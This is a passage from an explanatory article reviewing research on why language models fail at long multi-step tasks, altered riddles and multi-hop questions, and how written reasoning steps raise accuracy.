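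Thinking may not protect a model in every task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (*Contextual Drag*, 2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts contained errors structurally similar to the old ones. The effect persisted even when a model had successfully checked the earlier attempt or received outside feedback on it. The two studies may differ because a failed solution contains a whole line of argument that a model can repeat, whereas a wrong running total is only a number.

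Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in its context, and the fewer turns they kept, the better it did. Deleting old turns works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them, but it would fail in a task that depends on a figure from 50 turns earlier. *LEAD* (2026) compared cutting the context with isolating each step, and found that isolation was the main reason for reliable execution.

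Asking a model to check itself was less effective. Sinha and colleagues told the models to check their previous total in every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### How many steps fit in one reply

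A user with 300 transactions would normally paste in the whole list at once. Sinha and colleagues tested this case by putting many words in a single prompt and asking for the total. They looked for the longest list that each model totalled correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. Reasoning models handled far longer lists. The last column below gives the constant step accuracy that would produce each result, calculated by reversing the formula as 0.8^(1/H).

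| Model (2025) | Steps in one reply | Equivalent step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a difference in equivalent step accuracy of less than 0.2 percentage points.

Adding a list of numbers is a fairly easy test, because a model can add them in any order and combine partial sums. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested models on multiplying a chain of matrices, which is harder to divide up this way. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it they could multiply many more.

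### A plateau and then a steep fall

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent-error formula fits the data poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking enabled, on eight repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. They propose that attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token, is slightly imprecise, and that the small errors add up over a long series of similar tokens. In their account, the model outputs a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

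Their formula has two parameters. One, r, reflects the noise per token, and the other, q, is roughly the number of different ways in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

1 − exp(−1/(r × c²)).

This curve stays near 100% for longer than p^t does and then drops more steeply. The table compares the two curves for a model that succeeds half the time at 100 steps.

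| Steps | Independent errors, p^t | Raju and Netrapalli's formula with q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

If the second curve is right, a perfect result on 25 invoices is weak evidence that the chatbot can handle 100. The formula matched the measured accuracy well in most of the tests, which used about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. The formula fitted again when the prompt told the model which method to use.

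*The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), treats independent compounding as a baseline for comparison, "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It reports that long tasks often end either well or disastrously, with little in between. In its example, Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These meltdowns showed no clear connection with the context filling up. An average error rate would be too high for most such runs and far too low for the rest.

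### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long tasks concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The disks start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them all to the third. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

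To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to nearly zero. As the models approached this point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

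Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied within days that the test had confused reasoning with typing out a long answer. Some models had written that they would stop "to avoid making this too long". The test had also included river-crossing puzzles with no solution and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print all 32,767 moves of the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm figure. A correct program contains the complete method, so a model that can write one has a plan for solving the puzzle.

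Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Hanoi puzzles and the impossible river crossings in a revised version of their paper, but they defended their conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could run out of space. Turning off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens did not prevent the collapse. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help either, although following a method should be much easier than finding one. Shojaee and colleagues also object that standard programs for the puzzle probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without being able to reason through the steps.

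Later experiments suggest that the limit on output length was not the main cause of failure on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position the previous moves had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no model ran out of tokens. Neither result rules out accumulated errors, since solving the eight-disk puzzle in small batches still takes 255 correct moves.

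Sinha and colleagues accept that the models failed but attribute the failure to execution. They argue that the models must have had the correct plan, because they follow it for many moves before going wrong. Raju and Netrapalli tested this explanation by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk solution. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised list would be useless, and explained exactly which disk to move at every point. Accuracy still collapsed, and the decline followed their curve for accumulated errors.

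The timing of the mistakes is also evidence against a constant error rate. If half of the attempts at eight disks had gone wrong by move 40, a model with a constant error rate would get each move right about 98.3% of the time and solve five disks only 58% of the time. Claude's near-perfect results at five disks fit much better with accuracy that stays level and then falls steeply.

The evidence suggests that chatbots fail at the Tower of Hanoi because they make mistakes in carrying out the method, not because they don't know it. The remaining dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means, since Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps accurately as part of it. When a chatbot knows the method but makes mistakes applying it, a user can ask for a program instead, which would not help if the chatbot had the wrong method.

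In river-crossing puzzles, models fail mainly because a valid plan is hard to find, not because execution errors build up over many moves. Pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. Shojaee and colleagues found that models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few solutions exist.

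### Tests of newer models

Models released since then still do worse on longer tasks, although most of the newer tests combine planning with execution. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report that accuracy dropped abruptly as the puzzles grew, and argue that it would decline gradually if a model were using a real algorithm. That argument is weak for the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a 99.5% chance of getting every move right, whatever the puzzle's size, would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with eight and less than 1% with ten.

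*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026) contains 46 long tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Grok 4.5 completed 28.3% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 completed 15.2% each. With partial credit, Grok 4.5 averaged 0.51 out of 1, so it often got well into a task without finishing it.

*ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tests how well models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, write code for working 3D scenes. Scores fell as the number of connected stages grew. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and one of the two Fable 5.1 set-ups scored about a fifth of their short-sequence scores. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model can affect how long a task it can handle.

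Other results show that long chains can succeed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length code, using 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The model kept an explicit record of the current values, and the set-up compared repeated attempts to make individual operations more reliable.

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open models on chains of rules such as "if A then B, if B then C". Most stayed close to perfect at up to 128 steps. However, the correct answer was always "True", so getting it right does not prove that a model checked every step. When Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted the chain, models without reasoning training almost never gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate". The prompt did not specify that answer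 for contradictions, so some models may have misunderstood the options.

### Signs of a derailed chain

After a model makes a mistake, it usually continues in the same confident tone. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes Qwen3-4B attempting a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which needs at least 127 moves. The first 22 moves were correct. Move 23 put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3, and about 40 more invalid moves followed. The answer ended at move 63 with the claim that all the disks had reached the final peg. A reader could reject it from the move count alone, because 63 is the minimum for six disks and too few for seven.

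Counting the results helps with other tasks too. A list of 300 transactions should produce 300 balances, and a phrase such as "the pattern continues" means the chatbot has skipped some. A task that takes more steps than expected often contains errors too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

Another sign is a line that does not follow from the one before it. According to Utsho and colleagues, a typical Hanoi error is to move a disk that is not on top of its peg, which means the model has the current position wrong. The equivalent in a bank account is a line that starts with a different balance from the one the previous line ended with. A balance that rises after a withdrawal is an equally clear sign.

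Some chains of reasoning repeat themselves without breaking any rule. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) shows a model reconsidering a Tower of Hanoi problem repeatedly in almost the same words. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle together, the copies often made only legal moves but kept moving disks back and forth. When a position or argument keeps recurring, the chatbot is no longer making progress.

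If a running balance ends on the wrong figure, the reader can find the first mistake without checking every line, by comparing the chatbot's balance halfway down the list with the correct one from a spreadsheet. If they match, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating this halving finds the mistake in 300 lines with at most nine comparisons, provided that no later error cancels an earlier one. Copying the last correct balance and the remaining transactions into a new chat is then safer than asking for a correction in the old one, where the wrong figures are still in the context.

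## Unfamiliar problems and unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps

Chatbots also get short problems wrong, including some that need almost no arithmetic, when the problems differ from the text they were trained on. The numbers or wording may be new while the reasoning stays the same. A well-known puzzle may have one condition changed, so that the usual answer is wrong. Or the model may have to discover the rules of an environment by acting in it, as in an unknown game without instructions. A model can handle one of these and fail at another. It can also fail to combine the facts a question requires, even when it can supply each one.

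### The same puzzle with new numbers

In the Alice in Wonderland problem, Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If she has three brothers and four sisters, the answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. The reasoning is the same whatever the numbers are, so a model that understands the problem should do about equally well on every version.

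In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested models on four versions of a problem, with numbers no larger than seven, and asked each model at least 30 times per version and prompt. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another. Scores varied sharply between versions whether the prompt encouraged careful thinking or allowed only a number. On prompts that left room for reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, while most other models stayed below 40%. Models often gave confident, plausible explanations for wrong answers. On the versions with low scores, the most common answer was wrong, so taking the majority of many answers would not have helped.

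To check whether the models lacked a basic skill, such as following family relations, the researchers asked three easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original question. Models that had scored close to zero did well on all three, and their scores no longer swung much when the numbers changed. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them, and count Alice as a girl. Combining these operations may be part of the difficulty, since each easier question tests only some of them. But every version of the original question requires the same combination, so this does not explain why changing the numbers mattered so much. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the structure that the versions share.

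Some models improved on the puzzle without getting better at similar ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem. It solved nearly all the original versions, even with Bob in Alice's place, but did badly on an unpublished version that included both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the original problem was in its training data. They deliberately produced the same pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most of the original versions but stayed poor on the version with both Alice and Bob.

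Reasoning models did better, though the accuracy of many still depended on the numbers in the problem. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces got 0.3% right, despite scoring 94% on a much harder set of mathematics problems. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly and averaged above 70%. The journal version of the study dates from January 2026, but most of the models it tested are from 2023 to early 2025, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

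Models can sometimes cope with new numbers. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, varied ordinary school word problems in much the same way, and Nezhurina and colleagues point out that GPT-4o handled those variations well. Rewording can also have little effect. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports an experiment that disguised noughts and crosses as a game in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The two games are equivalent because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. Models played about as well with the disguises as without them. They often recognised the original game, so they may sometimes have used remembered strategies, but recognition dropped sharply in the heavier disguises.

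*Beyond Memorization* (2026) found a similar pattern in puzzles about what each character knows about the others' knowledge. Most models solved the classic puzzles even after extensive rewording, but struggled when the characters' situations were no longer symmetrical, which requires different reasoning.

### A famous puzzle with one condition changed

A well-known riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday.

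In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They gave both versions to nine models in separate prompts, ten times per question, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged whether each answer was correct and whether it relied on a trick or took the question literally. A person checked 240 of these judgements and mostly agreed.

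The models looked for a trick in 82.7% of their responses to the genuine riddles and 49.7% of those to the altered ones, so they adjusted to the change, but much too little. Their accuracy fell from 84.9% on the genuine riddles to 50.7% on the altered ones, where 90.8% of the errors came from inventing a trick. The 100 people in a parallel experiment did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the genuine ones.

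A question ending in "How is this possible?" invites a clever answer, and Fascendini and colleagues accept that the models could have rationally inferred from riddles found online that the user wanted one. But people who read the same misleading questions looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered ones.

To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The table shows how many riddles each model reproduced almost exactly, alongside its accuracy on both sets.

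| Model | Riddles recalled almost exactly | Accuracy on genuine riddles | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
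| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Memorizing a riddle helped models solve the original but made them worse at solving an altered version. A one-standard-deviation improvement in a model's recall of a riddle came with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version.

Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered ones, while every other model did so in more than a third. A model can therefore remember a riddle without repeating its answer. Hidden reasoning might explain some of the difference. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model had thinking enabled, but a January 2026 LessWrong post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, notes that users could not turn reasoning off in the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. If the same was true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, it may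 have reasoned before answering.

The same error occurs in probability puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a modified version in which the contestant should not switch, and several models still recommended switching. Switching would always lose, for example, if the host offered it only to contestants who had picked the prize.

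Everyday questions can contain the same kind of trap. One question in Tang's *BrainBench* (2026) is whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there. Across 100 questions with misleading cues, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 80.3% and GPT-5.4 without it scored 70.7%. Thinking added only about three percentage points to either model's score. The eight models tested averaged 40% on questions like the one about the car, although there were only five. Tang did not formally test people, so the claim that anyone would find the questions easy is an assumption.

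Models do much better when the prompt states the unusual rule. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described a football shoot-out with a changed rule, such as one point for every miss, and asked models who had won. Models without reasoning training were right about 90% of the time, and the two reasoning models were right every time. Models may do better here than on BrainBench because the football prompts state the rule, while the user returning a car never mentions that the car must make the trip.

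### Facts that a model knows but does not combine

A question can also be unfamiliar because it joins facts that rarely appear together, such as "What is the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set?" The compositionality gap measures how often a model gets the whole question wrong when it answers every part correctly.

In a small test in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B answered both parts of all 20 questions correctly but only 12 of the combined questions. A typical error in the three small models tested was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark" instead of "Copenhagen".

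In 2022, Press and colleagues described the gap in GPT-3 models answering two-step questions about celebrities and general knowledge. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it in later models on four tasks, including naming the capital of the country where a park is located and adding 100 to a number before doubling it. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested to 39% in the largest, but it did not shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than comparable models from the same company. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

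A model may answer a two-step question correctly without going through both steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for signs of the intermediate answer in the internal values of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the model translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they could not detect the director. The model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year, perhaps because training had linked the two.

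*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tried to rule out such direct links by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Without written steps, the best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, so two questions with the same logical form can differ greatly in difficulty.

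Newer models do better than older ones even when they must answer immediately. The LessWrong post gives the example "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-step questions right and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four steps. For Gemini 3 Pro, the prompts included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and the workaround to stop the model from reasoning may not have worked every time.

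The same post revisits a January 2023 prediction by Leo Gao, who expected models to keep struggling with questions such as the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). By the time of the post, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly in all 128 attempts without written steps. A harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

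Experiments that control the training data suggest why the gap exists. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used small GPT-2 models trained on facts about invented people. In one condition, the training data included combined facts about some people but only separate facts about others. The model then answered 71% of new two-step questions about the first group and 1% of those about the second, even though it could recall 80% of the second group's individual facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the largest models trained, with 8 billion parameters, had barely begun to combine two facts without written steps. The best got about 50% on a question where guessing gives 33%.

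Writing out the intermediate answer removes most of the difficulty, because the model then has to make only one connection at a time. The self-ask prompt does this by having the model pose and answer the smaller questions first. Correct steps can still end in a wrong answer. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. The model correctly wrote that *Moonstruck*'s director was born in 1926 and *Please Give*'s in 1960, and concluded that *Moonstruck*'s director was older, but then answered *Please Give*.

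Chu and colleagues collected 2,598 responses from three fairly small models. In 145 of them, every step was sound, but the reasoning did not support the answer or did not address the question. In 69 of these, the model worked out the right answer and then gave a different one. In 51, it pursued something the user had not asked about. Comparing the last step with both the question and the final answer catches many such errors.

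### Matching fragments of earlier solutions

The best-known account of these failures, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), proposes that transformers solve problems with many steps by matching fragments of solutions they have seen, without learning a general method. Multiplying 7 by 49, for example, involves working out 7 × 9 = 63, writing the 3 and carrying the 6, then adding the 6 to 7 × 4 to get 34, which gives 343. On this account, a model that has often seen this series of steps can reproduce it inside a longer multiplication, but has no general rule to apply when the series is unfamiliar.

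The researchers tested multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem that involves choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two neighbours. GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written steps.

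To test the idea of matching, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a diagram of steps and counted how often parts of it had appeared in the training data. Parts of problems the model solved correctly had appeared significantly more often than parts of problems it got wrong. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the written steps, so the model had apparently not reached those answers by following the steps.

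This evidence is consistent with matching but does not prove it, because it shows only that frequency and success are correlated. A model that had partly learned the general method might also do better on the steps it had practised most. Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors in execution would multiply as problems grew, and doubted that step-by-step instructions could overcome this. Later reasoning models handled much longer problems than those results suggested, as GPT-5's long running sums show, and one of the small transformers that Bai and colleagues trained learned a complete method for multiplying four-digit numbers. *Faith and Fate* therefore describes the models of 2023 better than it describes a permanent limit of transformers.

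### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a more demanding test of novelty, gives the model no question. It is a collection of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so it is not simply the share of levels completed.

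People could solve all of the games, but the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. The foundation argued that a model's ability to reason, unlike a person's, was still tied to the subjects its training had covered.

Slightly later models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff examined 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered within six steps that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never realised that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy a target picture.

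The models also mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its actions on that theory. Winning one level did not always help a model with the next. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions under the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, and the model never recovered from the mistake.

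Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% with a second set-up, which keeps its hidden reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. Across levels of reasoning effort, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard set-up and were at least 96.7% with the second.

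Much of GPT-6 Astra's difficulty in the standard set-up therefore came from lacking a record of its earlier thinking, rather than from an inability to work out the rules. The missing record does not fully explain the earlier failures, because GPT-5.5 scored less than 0.5% where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With its state kept and reasoning effort at the maximum, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, so it was not trying everything until something worked. In its notes, it used short symbolic descriptions to record where things were, what each control did and which moves came next.

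### Whether models only recombine what they have seen

GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence against the claim that a model can solve a problem only after seeing a close match in training. The model worked out the rules of games that designers had made to be unlike existing ones, using fewer actions than most people. It may have practised on other games of this general kind. The foundation believes something similar happened with the two earlier ARC tests, whose private tasks closely resembled the public ones. But the model would still have had to apply that practice to new rules, which it could not have done if the claim were true.

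A weaker claim, that models build new solutions out of familiar parts, is much harder to refute and is also true of people. GPT-6 Astra's notes described games that were uncommon in training data, using coordinates, variables and code-like commands, which are all common there. The more useful question is how far a model can go in combining such parts, and the answer has changed a great deal since 2023.

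A separate problem is that models can give the well-known answer to a riddle that has been altered. ARC-AGI-3 games have no famous solution to remember, so a high score on them does not guarantee that a model will notice a changed condition in a familiar riddle. Fascendini and colleagues tested models from before GPT-6 Astra, and the newest may do better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real tasks.

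What a model learns in training can also fail to carry over to harder problems of the same type. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correctly working backwards from the output of a short program to the inputs that could have produced it. On problems like those it had practised, the model reasoned backwards through the program in 85% of its responses and reached about 90% accuracy. On harder problems, it often abandoned this method and guessed whole inputs one after another. Its accuracy fell to 6% on programs that changed the length of the input. Adding training problems with only one possible answer made the model keep reasoning backwards far more often and improved its accuracy on the harder problems. Whether a method carries over therefore depends partly on the training problems, and users normally cannot find out what those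 were.

### Testing an answer by changing one condition

A user can check whether a chatbot has accounted for an unusual condition by changing that condition and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. The changed question should have a different answer that the user can work out beforehand. It should also go into a new chat so that the chatbot cannot copy its earlier reply.

In a famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the puzzle is changed so that the bat costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents. A chatbot that still answers 5 cents has missed the change and answered the famous puzzle instead.

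The same method works for practical questions. Suppose a sales tax has just fallen from 20% to 15%, and the shopkeeper with 200 invoices wants to know whether the chatbot is using the new rate. The shopkeeper can ask for the tax on a £200 invoice at each rate, which should be £40 at the old rate and £30 at the new one. If the chatbot gives £40 both times, it has not applied the new rate given in the prompt. If it gives £40 and £30, it is probably using the right rate, although it may still make arithmetic errors on the other invoices.

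One correct answer is limited evidence that a chatbot can reliably solve a type of problem. GPT-4 could solve the Alice puzzle with one set of numbers and fail with another. Trying two or three sets of numbers gives better evidence, as does asking the same question again in a new chat. In Tang's test, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gave correct answers 80.3% of the time, but it got only 74% of the questions right on every attempt.

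It also helps to change something that should not affect the answer, such as the names or the order of the facts. If the answer changes, the chatbot is responding to the wording. If a change that should affect the answer does not, the user can state the overlooked condition at the start of the question and test again.

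## Why working in steps raises accuracy

Writing out intermediate answers closes most of the compositionality gap and lets reasoning models total lists of hundreds of numbers. Yet the steps add no new information, since everything in them comes from the question and the model itself. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which concern how much work a transformer can do before it writes a token, which facts appear together in its training data, and how many answers it has to choose between at once.

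### Work that has to be done in order

A transformer can add sequential steps to its computation only by writing tokens and reading them back. Some tasks don't need these extra steps, because the model can do the work in parallel however long the input is. Others need more steps as the input grows, because each stage depends on the result of an earlier one.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved this for evaluating expressions with brackets and solving sets of linear equations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer these problems directly for every length of input unless its size grows faster than any fixed power of the length. A transformer of fixed size can solve them all if it writes out its working. Five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations. For example, given (2 + 3) × (7 −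 4), the model does one operation at a time and copies the rest, writing 5 × (7 − 4), then 5 × 3, then 15.

The proof that direct answers must fail assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. It roughly means that circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything that slightly deeper ones can. Feng and colleagues also used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so that every number fits in one token. Their results are therefore about the order of operations and do not cover the difficulties of adding or multiplying long numbers.

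In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of steps affects what a transformer can do. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, with a rough number of steps when n is 1,000.

| Written steps | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
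| About log n | 10 | At most slightly more |
| About n | 1,000 | Follow any system that moves between a fixed number of states |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Find out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | | Solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a simple computer. Each token it writes records one step of the computer's work, including what changed in its memory. To write the next token, the transformer uses these records to find the current value at the place the computer is reading. Merrill and Sabharwal did not find any specific problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps, so a few lines of working may add little on a long sequential task.

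Later results agree. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T steps, a fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers without written steps can do no more than fixed-depth circuits under essentially all known results, while transformers with unlimited steps can carry out any computation.

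These theorems show what a transformer could do with the right parameters, not what it learns to do. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limits apply to trained models too, because training can't teach a transformer to do something that no transformer of its kind can do. The positive results don't guarantee that training will find the right parameters. The theorems also show that some inputs are too long for a particular model, but they don't give the length at which it will start to fail.

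### Testing the limit on depth

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples of each task to test whether they could learn these methods. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were almost perfect, even on equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models trained to give only the answer mostly scored below 60%, although some had more layers. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18, which suggests it had learned at least part of a general method.

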